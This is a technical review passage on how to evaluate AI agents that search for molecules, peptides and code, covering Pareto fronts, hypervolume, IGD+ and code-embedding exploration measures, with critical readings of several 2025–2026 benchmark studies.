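| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 |

D dominates B because it is better on both objectives. In every other pair, each molecule beats the other on one objective, so the front is A, C and D. If the agent had not found D, the front would be A, B and C. This front is based only on the candidates the agent has tested, and the *true front*, which is based on every possible candidate, is usually unknown.

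A simpler approach is to add the objectives together with fixed weights. With equal weights, A, B and C all score 0.55. A wins if potency has more weight, and C wins if safety does. B is the most balanced, but no choice of weights makes it the outright winner, so a search that keeps only the candidate with the highest weighted score could easily discard it. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping every non-dominated candidate during the search and applying the user's preferences only at the end. The system rewrites an agent's instructions for tasks such as planning a trip, and scores each attempt for task success, quality of the steps taken, and safety. With seven attempts per request, it scored higher on task success and quality of steps than a search with fixed weights. To choose from the front, it first removes any candidate that does worse than the original instructions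 on task success or safety.

A front of this kind differs from the best-so-far curve that Yang and Cao call by the same name. When the budget runs out, only the last point on their curve is useful, while a front of potency against safety still offers several molecules to choose from. In *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of 20 computational biology tasks, each point on the front is a whole agent, plotted by mean score and cost per task. GPT 5.6 Sol was on that front and Claude Opus 4.8 was not. Such a front can help a user choose a model, but it doesn't describe the candidates either model proposed.

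### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a whole front to one number, the size of the region that its candidates dominate. The researcher chooses a reference point r, normally worse than any candidate of interest. With two objectives, each candidate a covers the rectangle that has r and a at opposite corners, and the hypervolume of a set S is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once:

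HV(S; r) = area of the union, over all a in S, of [r₁, a₁] × [r₂, a₂]

The area for A, B and C can be calculated by cutting the region into vertical strips at each molecule's potency. The height of each strip is the best safety score among the molecules whose potency is at or above the strip's right edge. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

| | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (−0.2, −0.2) |
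|---|---|---|
| Strip up to C's potency | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44 |
| Strip from C's potency to B's | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Strip from B's potency to A's | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| **A, B and C together** | **0.44** | **0.84** |
| **D alone** | 0.7 × 0.7 = **0.49** | 0.9 × 0.9 = **0.81** |

D alone has a larger hypervolume than the other three together when measured from the first reference point, but a smaller one from the second. Moving the reference point outwards by a distance d on both objectives adds a band of width d along each axis, plus a corner of area d² that is the same for every set. The length of each band is the set's best score on that objective. A, B and C have a best score of 0.9 on both objectives, so their bands add 1.8 × d, while D's add only 1.4 × d. D starts 0.05 ahead, so the order changes at d = 0.125. A more distant reference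 point therefore favours sets with extreme candidates over sets with balanced ones.

Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, give a similar example, in which two extreme candidates have a smaller hypervolume than four intermediate ones with one reference point (11 against 19) and a larger one with another (96 against 94). *Dominance Move* (2017) contains a third example. Li and colleagues recommend a distant reference point when the user wants extreme candidates. They found no consensus for other cases, but a common rule places the reference point beyond the front's worst value on each objective by a tenth of the front's range. Without that margin, the extreme candidates would add nothing to the hypervolume.

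Researchers who pick the reference point after seeing the results could pick one that favours their own method. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) derives the point from a random sample of solutions. *RaMMOBO* (2026), which tests a form of Bayesian optimisation with up to 14 objectives, fixes the reference point before the search and uses the same one for every method.

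Hypervolume also depends on the scale of each objective. Multiplying every potency score and the reference point's potency by ten multiplies every hypervolume by ten, which doesn't change the ranking. A nonlinear scale can change it. If the evaluator reported the square root of potency instead, A, B and C would score 0.61 from the reference point (0, 0) and D would score 0.59. Dominance wouldn't change, since the square root keeps the molecules in the same order of potency. Chemists make this kind of choice when they decide whether to record potency as a concentration or as its logarithm.

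Hypervolume is popular despite these problems because it respects dominance. If every candidate in one set has an equal or better counterpart in a second set, but not the other way round, the second set always has the larger hypervolume, as long as the candidates lie within the reference point. Li and colleagues note that very few measures guarantee this. Hypervolume also rewards the quality of the candidates and their spread along the front. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) explains that researchers first proposed it for comparing algorithms, then built it into the algorithms to decide which candidates to keep. The main drawback of hypervolume is its computing time, which rises steeply with the number of objectives.

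### Distances and the size of the front

Other measures use distances to a reference front, and lower values are better. *Generational distance* averages the distance from each candidate to the nearest point on the reference front. *Inverted generational distance*, or IGD, averages the distance from each reference point to the nearest candidate, so it also penalises a set that leaves part of the front uncovered.

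Straight-line distance has a flaw, because a candidate can be far from a reference point by being better than it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two objectives that should be as low as possible. The candidate (2, 5) dominates (3, 9), but if the reference points are (1, 0) and (0, 10), the dominated candidate has the lower generational distance, 3.2 against 5.1. The modified versions, GD+ and IGD+, count only the objectives on which a candidate falls short of the reference point. This gives distances of 2 and 3, in the right order. For objectives that should be high, the formula for IGD+ is

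IGD+(S, R) = (1/|R|) × Σ over r in R of the smallest ‖max(r − a, 0)‖ for any a in S

where R is the reference front and ‖ ‖ is ordinary length. Take A, C and D as the reference front. The set A, B, C matches two of these exactly, and its nearest candidate to D is B, which falls short by 0.2 on potency and 0.1 on safety, a distance of 0.22. The average is 0.07. D alone falls 0.2 short of A on potency and 0.2 short of C on safety, for an average of 0.13. IGD+ therefore prefers the three molecules, while hypervolume measured from (0, 0) prefers D.

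The reference front in this example came from the sets under comparison. Researchers usually build it this way because they don't know the true front, but the result then depends on which methods they include. In another example from Li and colleagues, one set has a better (lower) IGD than a second, 1.41 against 2.12. Adding a third method, whose candidates are close to the second set's, reverses the order, with the first set at 1.82 and the second at 1.72. Even a perfect score would mean only that a method matched the best candidates found by any method in the comparison, and the score would not penalize a method for missing a region that all the others missed too.

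On a small problem, researchers can find the true front by testing every candidate. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple resource-allocation problems and divides each policy's hypervolume by that of the true front. It also reports the proportion of each policy's solutions that are non-dominated. Hypervolume ignores dominated solutions, so a policy that mostly produces them can have the same hypervolume as a reliable one if its few non-dominated solutions are good enough.

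The simplest measure is the number of candidates on the front, but this can fall when the search improves. Suppose an agent has found A, B and C and then discovers a molecule that scores 0.95 on both objectives. It dominates all three, so the front shrinks from three members to one, while the hypervolume measured from (0, 0) rises from 0.44 to 0.90. With a fixed reference point and scale, the hypervolume never falls as a search adds candidates. The count can also rise without progress, since copies of a good candidate don't dominate one another.

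None of these measures accounts for which part of the front the user cares about. Li and colleagues describe two collections of software test suites, scored on cost and on the share of the code they test. The first collection includes a suite that tests all of the code at a cost of 450, while the cheapest such suite in the second costs 500. A team that insists on full coverage should therefore prefer the first collection. But the second scores better on eight common measures, including hypervolume (0.77 against 0.43), because its cheap, incomplete suites are better, including one that tests no code at zero cost.

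### A ligand search by La Agente Óptima

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 system in which a language model sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation. In one test, the system searched for phosphines, molecules that chemists attach to a metal catalyst to adjust how it works. A phosphine has three chemical groups around a phosphorus atom. The test allowed 12 groups, and the same group could appear more than once, so there were 364 possible phosphines if order is ignored.

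The search minimised four objectives. Two were the distances of electronic properties from target values. One property measures how readily the molecule gives up electrons, and the other is a gap between energy levels that relates to stability. The other two objectives were the volume above a threshold and the number of atoms other than hydrogen. A quantum-chemistry program calculated the properties.

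GPT-5.5 agents wrote the code and chose eight varied starting molecules. The optimiser, a separate service, then chose 20 more, two at a time. At that point the operator asked the agent how much longer to continue. The agent replied that the hypervolume was levelling off but that new front members were still appearing. It recommended continuing for ten more molecules, but stopping earlier if the hypervolume rose by less than about 1 per cent and no new molecule came close to the targets. The operator asked for 20 more instead. The paper's main text shortens the agent's advice to a recommendation to stop.

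Over the 48 evaluations, the hypervolume rose from 0.791 to 1.038 and the front grew from 3 members to 17. The last 20 molecules accounted for most of the front's late growth but only about 7 per cent of the hypervolume. The agent was right about diminishing returns, which were not visible from the size of the front alone.

The final hypervolume of 1.038 is not a percentage of the best possible result. Möller and colleagues rescaled each objective using the range of all 48 results, so the 0.791 for the first eight molecules depends partly on molecules tested later. They also didn't compare the optimiser with random selection. Forty randomly chosen molecules would almost certainly have raised the hypervolume too, and the test doesn't show how much better the optimiser did. They could have found the true front by running the calculations for all 364 molecules. The 48 calculations took 15.8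 minutes of computing time in total, so all 364 would have taken about two hours, less than the session's three hours and eleven minutes.

No molecule met both electronic targets, because the chemical groups that bring one property close to its target push the other away from its own. The best molecule for each target was already among the agent's eight starting choices. The optimiser found smaller molecules with similar electronic properties. One had seven fewer heavy atoms than the best molecule for the first target and came within 0.03 electronvolts of its result. These are improvements on the stated objectives, but they matter only to a chemist who wants small molecules.

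The operator set the threshold for volume, one of the four objectives, so high that only one of the 48 molecules exceeded it. The search effectively had three objectives, but the hypervolume still rose. In another of the system's searches, for molecules that could be used in lasers, the front included one that emits almost no light. It was on the front because another objective rewarded its rigid structure, and the agent flagged it as impractical.

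The agent may also have to write an objective itself. In a five-day search for better conditions for a chemical reaction, the operator asked for a high yield and greener chemistry, and the agent wrote a "green score" that penalised the use of catalyst, reagents and light. After 20 experiments, the front ran from a yield of 15.2 per cent at a green score of 100 to a yield of 48.5 per cent at 82.5. Möller and colleagues say that the formula resembles ones that human operators had written for other experiments, which is some reassurance that it was sensible. Hypervolume can't test this, because it is calculated from the scores that the formula produces. The operator later asked for yield alone, and three more experiments raised the highest yield to 58.8 per cent. The front shows that the green score at the highest yield fell from 82.5 to 74.4.

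### A peptide search with equal budgets

The ligand search had no competing method. *Bridging the Evidence-to-Execution Gap* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a controlled comparison run in October 2026. Its agent, EASER, designs antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria. The three objectives are that the peptides act against *E. coli*, do not destroy red blood cells, and are not toxic.

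A language model, DeepSeek Flash, directs a separate generator that writes the peptides. The researchers had trained three adjustments that push the generator's output towards each objective. In each round, the language model reads evidence from the scientific literature and the results so far, then proposes four interventions. Each intervention specifies the peptides to start from, the positions to change and how strongly to apply each adjustment. The generator writes 16 peptides for each intervention, and the language model divides another 160 among the interventions that look most promising. With 32 fresh peptides, this makes 256 per round, or 2,560 over ten rounds.

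Every method had the same budget of 2,560 candidates, and the main comparisons used six runs of each. One set of prediction programs guided the search, and another, which the agent never saw, scored the peptides afterwards. Only peptides that passed a threshold of 0.5 on all three objectives counted. The reference point was (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the largest possible hypervolume was 0.5³, or 0.125. For IGD+, the researchers pooled the best peptides from all ten methods into a fixed front of 80 points.

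Four of the rival methods used the same generator and the same three adjustments, and differed only in how they chose the interventions:

| Method | Hypervolume | IGD+ (lower is better) | Peptides on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASER | 0.0450 | 0.0277 | 28.7 |
| Random interventions | 0.0389 | 0.0414 | 15.5 |
| LinUCB (a bandit rule) | 0.0373 | 0.0540 | 26.0 |
| NSGA-II (an evolutionary algorithm) | 0.0344 | 0.0588 | 12.7 |
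| Fixed settings | 0.0282 | 0.0781 | 23.3 |

EASER came first on every measure. Front size was a poor guide to the other measures, since fixed settings produced a larger front than random interventions but had the lowest hypervolume.

EASER's lead over random interventions is 16 per cent, but the runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.0086 for EASER and 0.0068 for random interventions. With six independent runs of each, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be luck. Zhang and Yang also checked whether the result depended on their scoring choices. When they subtracted a penalty from the scores of peptides with unusual physical properties, EASER's hypervolume was 0.0448 and that of random interventions was 0.0373. They also varied the threshold and the reference point. All these checks reuse the same peptides, so they can't rule out that EASER's lead came from lucky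 runs.

Using separate programs for the final scores helps guard against an agent that exploits its own feedback, but it is a weaker check than a laboratory test, which the study didn't include. The activity adjustment and the final activity predictor also have overlapping training data, so they may share some errors.

The comparison with random interventions helps separate the agent's contribution from the generator's. The generator alone had a hypervolume of 0.0350. Applying the adjustments at random raised it to 0.0389, and letting the agent choose them raised it to 0.0450. On these averages, the agent's choices account for about three fifths of the gain over the generator alone, and most of the final hypervolume was achieved without the agent. If Zhang and Yang had compared EASER only with other peptide generators, which scored between 0.0301 and 0.0362, a reader might have credited the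 whole difference to the agent.

The researchers also tested the language model's decisions more directly. They saved 30 states from partway through searches and gave the same model the same peptides, evidence and history under two sets of instructions. The model had to either propose four interventions straight away or first state the expected effects, supporting evidence and risks. Each version then produced 1,920 peptides with the same generator. Stating the hypotheses first raised the average gain in hypervolume from 0.0015 to 0.0024, and the number of peptides that passed the thresholds from 162 to 261. Since both versions used the same generator and information, this is better evidence than the final hypervolume that the quality of the agent's decisions matters.

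## Measuring how widely agents explore in machine-learning research

An agent that spends a hundred tests adjusting one training method can finish with the same score as an agent that tries a dozen methods. To find out whether wide exploration helps, researchers need to measure it separately from the score. When the candidates are programs, researchers can represent each version of the code as a point in space and measure the path the points trace.

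### From programs to a path

A code-embedding model converts a program into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Similar programs should get nearby vectors. The May 2026 version of *FML-bench* uses GraphCodeBERT, a 2020 model trained on source code and its data flow (which variables feed into which others). A program's vector should therefore change very little when a variable is renamed and more when the computation changes.

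Let e₁ to eₙ be the vectors of the n versions that ran successfully, ē their average, and b the vector of the baseline program. The benchmark has four measures of exploration:

- **Spread** = (1/n) × Σ ‖eₜ − ē‖, the average distance of the versions from their own centre.
- **Reach** = the largest ‖eₜ − b‖, the furthest the agent ever got from the baseline.
- **Uniqueness** = (number of clusters) / n, where a cluster is a group of versions whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The cut-off is equivalent to an angle of about 10 degrees.
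- **Effective dimension** = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², where λ₁ is the variance of the versions along the direction in which they vary most, λ₂ the variance along the next direction at right angles to it, and so on. It is 1 if all the versions lie on a line, and higher if they scatter evenly in many directions.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the baseline is at (10, 0). Agent A writes versions at (12, 0), (14, 0), (16, 0) and (18, 0). Agent B writes versions at (13, 0), (7, 0), (10, 3) and (10, −3).

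| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 2 | 3 |
| Reach | 8 | 3 |
| Uniqueness | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Effective dimension | 1 | 2 |

Agent A travels far in one direction, while agent B stays near the baseline but tries several directions, so either could be said to explore widely, depending on the measure. Uniqueness also ignores distance. All of A's versions count as one cluster because they lie in the same direction from the origin (0, 0). B's first two versions also count as one cluster, although they are on opposite sides of the baseline.

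### Six agents on 18 tasks

*FML-bench* applies these measures to 18 tasks from ten areas of machine-learning research, including learning from few labels, fairness, privacy, and making a language model forget particular data. In each task, the agent starts from a published method in a public codebase and tries to improve it. Each validation run takes at most 40 minutes on a single GPU.

The researchers ran six agents on every task for 100 steps, in three separate rounds, for a total of 324 runs. Each step was one validation test, so an agent could do any amount of reasoning between steps. All the agents used GPT-5.4 as their language model and shared a code editor that calls the model once per edit. At the end of each run, the software took the version with the best validation score and tested it once on held-out data.

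The outcome measure is the gain over the baseline divided by the range of the metric, with losses counted as zero. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, so a rise from 0.59 to 0.65 is an improvement of 0.06. Three tasks have metrics with no worst value, so for those the researchers divided by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score.

| Agent | Search strategy | Mean improvement | Spread | Reach | Uniqueness | Effective dimension |
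|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of past results | 0.193 | 28.4 | 139.6 | 0.047 | 1.45 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 23.4 | 110.6 | 0.034 | 1.71 |
| AIDE | Tree search that also repairs crashed programs | 0.178 | 16.2 | 73.0 | 0.036 | 2.97 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution with islands and archives | 0.151 | 10.9 | 42.4 | 0.080 | 3.72 |
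| The AI Scientist v1 | A separate chain of tests for each idea | 0.132 | 23.7 | 122.6 | 0.063 | 1.78 |
| AIRA | Tree search with the UCT rule | 0.132 | 14.6 | 71.2 | 0.041 | 2.75 |

The two leading agents nearly tied, although Autoresearch uses the simplest strategy and The AI Scientist v2 uses the most elaborate. They also beat the other agents about equally often, with average win rates of 57.4 per cent for Autoresearch and 58.5 per cent for The AI Scientist v2. The researchers conclude that a more complex strategy does not guarantee better results.

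They describe both leaders as well above the other four agents, but this is doubtful for AIDE. Based on the variation between rounds, each of the top three averages has a standard error of 0.010 to 0.013, so AIDE's deficit of about 0.015 could easily be due to chance. The bottom two agents are clearly behind on these tasks, though about 70 per cent of their deficit to The AI Scientist v2 comes from two tasks, one on privacy and one on continual learning (learning new classes without forgetting old ones).

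### Dense and sparse opportunities

The researchers attribute the near-tie to how often small edits improve the score. When opportunities are *dense*, most small edits help, so greedy search can improve the score one edit at a time. When they are *sparse*, most edits fail and progress needs a different approach. Greedy search then stalls, while tree and evolutionary searches can keep working on several candidates.

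To test this, they calculated an opportunity density for each run:

density = Σ gₖ / Σ (dₖ / reach)

Both sums cover only the versions that beat the baseline, where gₖ is a version's gain over the baseline and dₖ is its distance from it. The researchers averaged the densities for each task and split the tasks at the median into nine dense and nine sparse ones. Autoresearch ranked first on the dense tasks, with a mean improvement of 0.349. On the sparse tasks it ranked fifth of the six agents with 0.035, while The AI Scientist v2 ranked first with 0.067.

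This fits the hypothesis, but the formula doesn't measure how often edits succeed, because it leaves out the failures. Suppose that on one task, one edit in 100 beats the baseline, by 0.30, and on a second task, 90 edits in 100 beat it by 0.02 each. If every successful version is at the maximum distance, the first task has a density of 0.30 and the second 0.02. The first would then count as dense and the second as sparse, the opposite of what those words mean in the hypothesis. One of the nine "dense" tasks is training an image classifier under a strict privacy guarantee, where three of the six agents didn't beat the baseline on the held-out test in any round.

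The split therefore mostly separates tasks with large gains from tasks with small ones. Some gains are small because the baseline is already good. The baseline for detecting unfamiliar images scores 0.930 out of 1, so no agent could gain more than 0.07. One task, recognising digits whose colours are misleading, accounts for about 60 per cent of Autoresearch's deficit to The AI Scientist v2 in the sparse group, and results on that task varied widely between rounds.

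#### AdaptiveSearch

The researchers also built an agent, AdaptiveSearch, that starts with a greedy search and changes strategy when it stalls. After 51 tests, it begins to check how much its best validation score has risen over the last 50. If the rise is 0.025 or less, it permanently stops the greedy search and starts as many as three branches from its best candidates. The branches take turns, and each must begin with a different mechanism, not just new settings for an old one.

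The exploration measures help steer the search within each branch. When a branch stalls with low reach, the agent looks for deeper changes to the algorithm. When it stalls with a high effective dimension, the agent goes back to refining the last direction that worked.

AdaptiveSearch had a mean improvement of 0.208 on the same 18 tasks, compared with 0.193 for The AI Scientist v2 and 0.192 for Autoresearch. It nearly matched Autoresearch on the dense tasks (0.345 against 0.349) and scored about twice as high on the sparse ones (0.071 against 0.035). These results give some support to switching, but the overall lead is only about one standard error.

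AdaptiveSearch also had the advantage of information that the other agents lacked. It judges whether a branch's reach is low by comparing that reach with the greatest achieved on the same task in any of the 324 earlier runs. The researchers designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing results on these tasks, as Yang and Cao did with fluid search, so it needs testing on new tasks. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of switching from the benefit of the steering rules.

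*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) makes a similar proposal based on a single long run. Its hypothesis, which it leaves for later studies to test, is that most new candidates should build on the current best candidate, while a minority should try a neglected direction, return to an earlier branch point or combine two ideas that failed separately.

### Which measures predicted improvement

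The researchers calculated the correlation of twelve measures with final improvement across the 324 runs. They used Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the runs on two measures and range from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). They also repeated the calculation within the dense and sparse groups. These are seven of the twelve:

| Measure | All runs | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
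|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.784 | 0.830 | 0.589 |
| Step of first improvement | −0.291 | −0.437 | 0.017 |
| Effective dimension | −0.140 | −0.122 | −0.065 |
| Reach | 0.115 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Spread | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Uniqueness | 0.012 | −0.050 | 0.026 |
| Running time | −0.094 | 0.171 | 0.072 |

The first four were statistically significant across all runs. The researchers conclude that good agents improve early and explore far from the baseline but in few directions, and that the diversity of solutions doesn't matter.

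The evidence for focused exploration is weak. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, is 2.0 per cent for effective dimension and 1.3 per cent for reach. Their p-values are 0.011 and 0.039, and neither is below the threshold of about 0.004 that the usual correction for multiple comparisons gives for twelve measures. The p-values are also probably too low, because their calculation treats three rounds of the same agent on the same task as independent.

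AUC is the average height of the best-so-far curve, so a run that ends higher tends to have a higher AUC regardless of how it got there. If every run made all its progress in one jump at a random step, its AUC would be its final improvement multiplied by the fraction of the budget remaining after the jump. Typical improvements range from about 0.01 on one task to about 0.9 on another, so ranking the runs by AUC would still mostly rank them by final improvement. The researchers acknowledge this overlap but think it is too small to explain a correlation of 0.784. That is hard to accept without a calculation, given how widely the improvements vary.

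The step at which a run first improves overlaps less with the outcome, and its correlation easily passes the stricter test. This relationship disappears on the sparse tasks, where runs that made a larger share of their progress in the second half tended to finish higher (correlation 0.242).

Pooling runs from different tasks can also create or hide a correlation. Across all 324 runs, longer running times were associated with slightly worse results, but within each group of tasks they were associated with better results. The sparse tasks took about 38 hours per run and had small gains, while the dense tasks took about 21 hours and had large gains, so the pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between tasks.

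Reach seems to have the same problem. It averaged about 102 on the dense tasks and 85 on the sparse ones, which would produce a positive pooled correlation even if reach made no difference on any individual task. Within the two groups, the correlation nearly vanishes. Splitting tasks partly by their gains can itself weaken correlations within the groups, so the drop isn't conclusive. Comparing runs on the same task and then averaging over the tasks would be a better test.

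The researchers also calculated the correlations for each agent separately. The only significant correlations for the four exploration measures were AIDE's, at 0.329 for reach and −0.346 for effective dimension. The researchers partly attribute the success of The AI Scientist v2 to its reach, but the correlation for reach among that agent's runs was only 0.072.

A further test ran Autoresearch with different language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final results, GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved fastest but levelled off early. No single measure of search behaviour explained the differences in quality.

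### What the first version concluded

The first version of *FML-bench*, from October 2025, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its subtitle included the phrase "the importance of exploration breadth", and it advised researchers to prefer agents that try many different ideas. It tested three agents on eight tasks. The AI Scientist and AIDE each ran with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code ran with Claude Opus 4.1. It measured diversity as the spread of the code vectors in each agent's best round.

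The AI Scientist had the highest average diversity and the best results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it came first on four of the eight tasks. Diversity correlated positively with performance on six tasks, including continual learning (0.96) and fairness (0.86), and negatively on the other two.

These correlations look much stronger than those in the 2026 version, but each is based on only five points, one for each combination of agent and model. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Of the four reported correlations, only the one for continual learning does.

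The agents also completed very different numbers of steps. The AI Scientist completed all 100 steps on every task. AIDE completed 38 per cent with GPT-5 and 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because the cloud service it ran on sometimes failed. Claude Code often decided to stop early and completed only 7 per cent. On the generalisation task, AIDE with GPT-5 completed two steps, had a diversity of zero and did not improve on the baseline. An agent that tests more candidates has more chances both to find a good one and to explore widely, so these results can't separate the benefit of breadth from the benefit of running more tests.

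The first version also picked each agent's best round by its score on the test set, which favours agents whose results vary a lot. The 2026 version uses validation scores to select the program before the held-out test, and averages results over all three rounds. It also gives every agent the same model and number of steps.

Under these conditions, the correlation of spread with improvement was 0.094, too small to distinguish from zero, and the original AI Scientist tied for last place. The researchers now emphasise the direction of exploration over its breadth. The tasks, agents, models and editor all changed between the two versions, so comparing them can't show which change reversed the result. Still, the 2026 version is much better evidence, and it gives little support to the earlier advice.

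### Whether code distance measures different ideas

Both versions assume that programs with distant vectors contain different ideas. The 2026 researchers argue that GraphCodeBERT captures the code's structure as well as its wording, but they didn't check whether another embedding model gives the same results.

Reach and spread may partly measure the length of the program because of how the vectors are built. GraphCodeBERT can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software divides the editable files into chunks and adds up the chunks' vectors. Extra code can create another chunk, and its vector goes into the sum even if the program never uses that code. If length accounts for most of the movement, the versions will lie close to a line, which might help explain why the average effective dimensions are as low as 1.45.

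Conversely, the measure can miss a completely new idea when the edit is small. An agent may replace the loss function, which defines what the model learns to do, by changing five lines in a file of several hundred, so most of the text that goes into the vector stays the same. Autoresearch's uniqueness of 0.034 implies only about three clusters in roughly 80 working versions, and several agents averaged about two clusters on the sparse tasks. A measure that varies so little could easily miss a real benefit of diversity, so its correlation of 0.012 is weak evidence that diversity doesn't matter.

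*Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a related problem, *algorithmic mode collapse*, in which an agent keeps returning to a shrinking set of edits because they reliably improve the score. It cites research on self-play, where one model sets problems for another to solve. In that research, the outputs kept varying on the surface while their underlying patterns became more alike. If an agent's search collapsed in this way, its code could keep moving through vector space after the agent had run out of new ideas.

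Some researchers measure differences in what candidates do. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search with 15 older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on eight problems, producing 72,000 candidates. When the candidates were routes between cities, they calculated the distance between two candidates from the links both routes share. For equations and packing rules, they compared the two candidates' outputs on the same inputs. A candidate's *novelty* is its distance from the most similar earlier one.

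Average novelty did not predict the final result in this study either. Runs did better when the model more often refined candidates successfully, meaning that the new candidate beat its parent. A rate of successful refinement one standard deviation higher went with a final result about half a standard deviation higher. Large changes went with worse results, but this association disappeared once the analysis included the rate of successful refinement, which suggests that large changes did harm mainly because fewer of them succeeded. Novelty increased the chance of a new best score while the population was concentrated in a small region, but this benefit faded when the population was widely scattered.

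The rate of refinement overlaps with the final result, as AUC does, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment. They replaced some of a good refiner's candidates with those of a model about as good at solving the problem in one attempt but worse at refining. The more candidates they replaced, the worse the results became on the route and packing problems. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may differ in other ways, but the experiment is stronger evidence that refinement improves results than a correlation alone.

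Researchers can also compare the ideas directly. Cai and colleagues mapped idea basins using a language model's judgements of which programs work alike, then redrew the map with a second mathematical method. The new map matched 83 per cent of the judgements they had held back for testing, and the clusters remained, though with less distinct edges.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sorts each method that an agent proposes into one of seven to ten families from the research literature. It then calculates the entropy of the families in a moving window of 41 methods:

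H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of family i. With eight families, H is 3 bits if the agent uses all of them equally and zero if it uses only one. In most of the ten runs, the agents settled on a single family partway through. On average, only about a fifth of the final score came after they had narrowed their search. This could mean that early variety was productive, or simply that the first gains were the easiest. The measure ignores the length of the code, but two original methods can look alike if no family in the list fits them.

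*JANUS* (2026) measures what the agent intended. GPT-5.6 Sol reads each proposal without seeing its result and rates how strongly the proposal emphasises untested mechanisms. This rating can identify an exploratory idea that took five lines of code, but it relies on the agent's own description of its intent.

Studies may disagree about diversity partly because they measure it differently. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench. That finding and the null result for clusters of code vectors can both be correct.

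### What the shared editor removes

The shared editor in *FML-bench* makes the comparison of search strategies fairer, because an agent can't win just by having better editing tools. The researchers also removed literature search, plot analysis by a vision model, and averaging several training runs within one step. They acknowledge that the results may therefore understate what each complete agent can do.

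Removing literature search and averaging may also change how the agents rank. Literature search can supply ideas that the model would not have had, which matters most when small edits have stopped working. The researchers say that averaging affects the precision of scores, not the direction of the search. But noisy scores can change which candidate a strategy builds on, so losing averaging may hurt an agent designed to use it more than one that never did.

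The benchmark's version of Autoresearch differs greatly from Karpathy's original. It replaces his coding agent with a fixed program that calls GPT-5.4 for ideas and edits and keeps only the best candidate so far. Its near-tie with The AI Scientist v2 is therefore evidence about greedy search, and Karpathy's system with a full coding agent might do better or worse.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 AutoLab tasks in June and July 2026, using Claude Code as the common scaffold. When they gave GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code their native scaffolds instead, the results varied less between runs, but the best of three runs and the order of the models hardly changed. This suggests that a shared scaffold need not distort a ranking of models. However, Claude Code is itself a complete coding agent, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent has no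 tools.

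## Comparing agents' choices with those of a statistical optimiser

Distances between programs can show that an agent tried something unfamiliar, but not whether it was worth testing. One way to judge this is to use the predictions and uncertainties that guide Bayesian optimisation. These often come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is small near tested candidates and grows with distance from them.

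Suppose the optimiser's model predicts a yield of 80 per cent for one set of reaction conditions, give or take 2 points, and 70 per cent for another, give or take 15. An agent that picks the first is seeking a high yield, while one that picks the second is seeking information. A set with a predicted yield of 50 per cent, give or take 3, offers little of either. Researchers can classify an agent's choices this way even if the agent never calculated an uncertainty.

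### Seven searches with published answers

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) compares a statistical optimiser's choices with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. It uses seven published datasets, which cover conditions for two chemical reactions, variants of two proteins, self-assembling peptides, molecules for solar cells, and metal mixtures for catalysts. The datasets contain between 301 and about 159,000 candidates each. In each of ten rounds, the model chose three to ten candidates and the software looked up their measured values. A repeated test would return the same value, so the agents didn't face the choice between re-testing and exploring that Karim and Keon studied.

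The researchers varied how much chemical information they gave the models. In *default* mode, the prompt gave the chemicals' real names and properties. In *alias* mode, it kept the properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1". In *blind* mode, it contained no chemistry, and the model had to maximise an unknown function by combining options with names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

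Each language model ran with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and as an agent with a statistical tool. The tool fitted the same statistical model as the optimiser, and the agent chose the rule for ranking suggestions. The researchers repeated every combination 15 times. They dropped an eighth dataset because the language models seemed to have memorised it. When the dataset used real names, every language model proposed one of the three best candidates out of 192 in its first batch, but they stopped doing so when aliases replaced the names.

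The main score was the area under the best-so-far curve, rescaled so that random selection scored 0 and the best statistical method on each dataset scored 1. No configuration reached 1 on average, but this is a demanding standard because the best method differed between datasets and the researchers identified it afterwards. No configuration clearly beat the average of the statistical methods either. In default mode, however, the language models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell molecules and the peptides.

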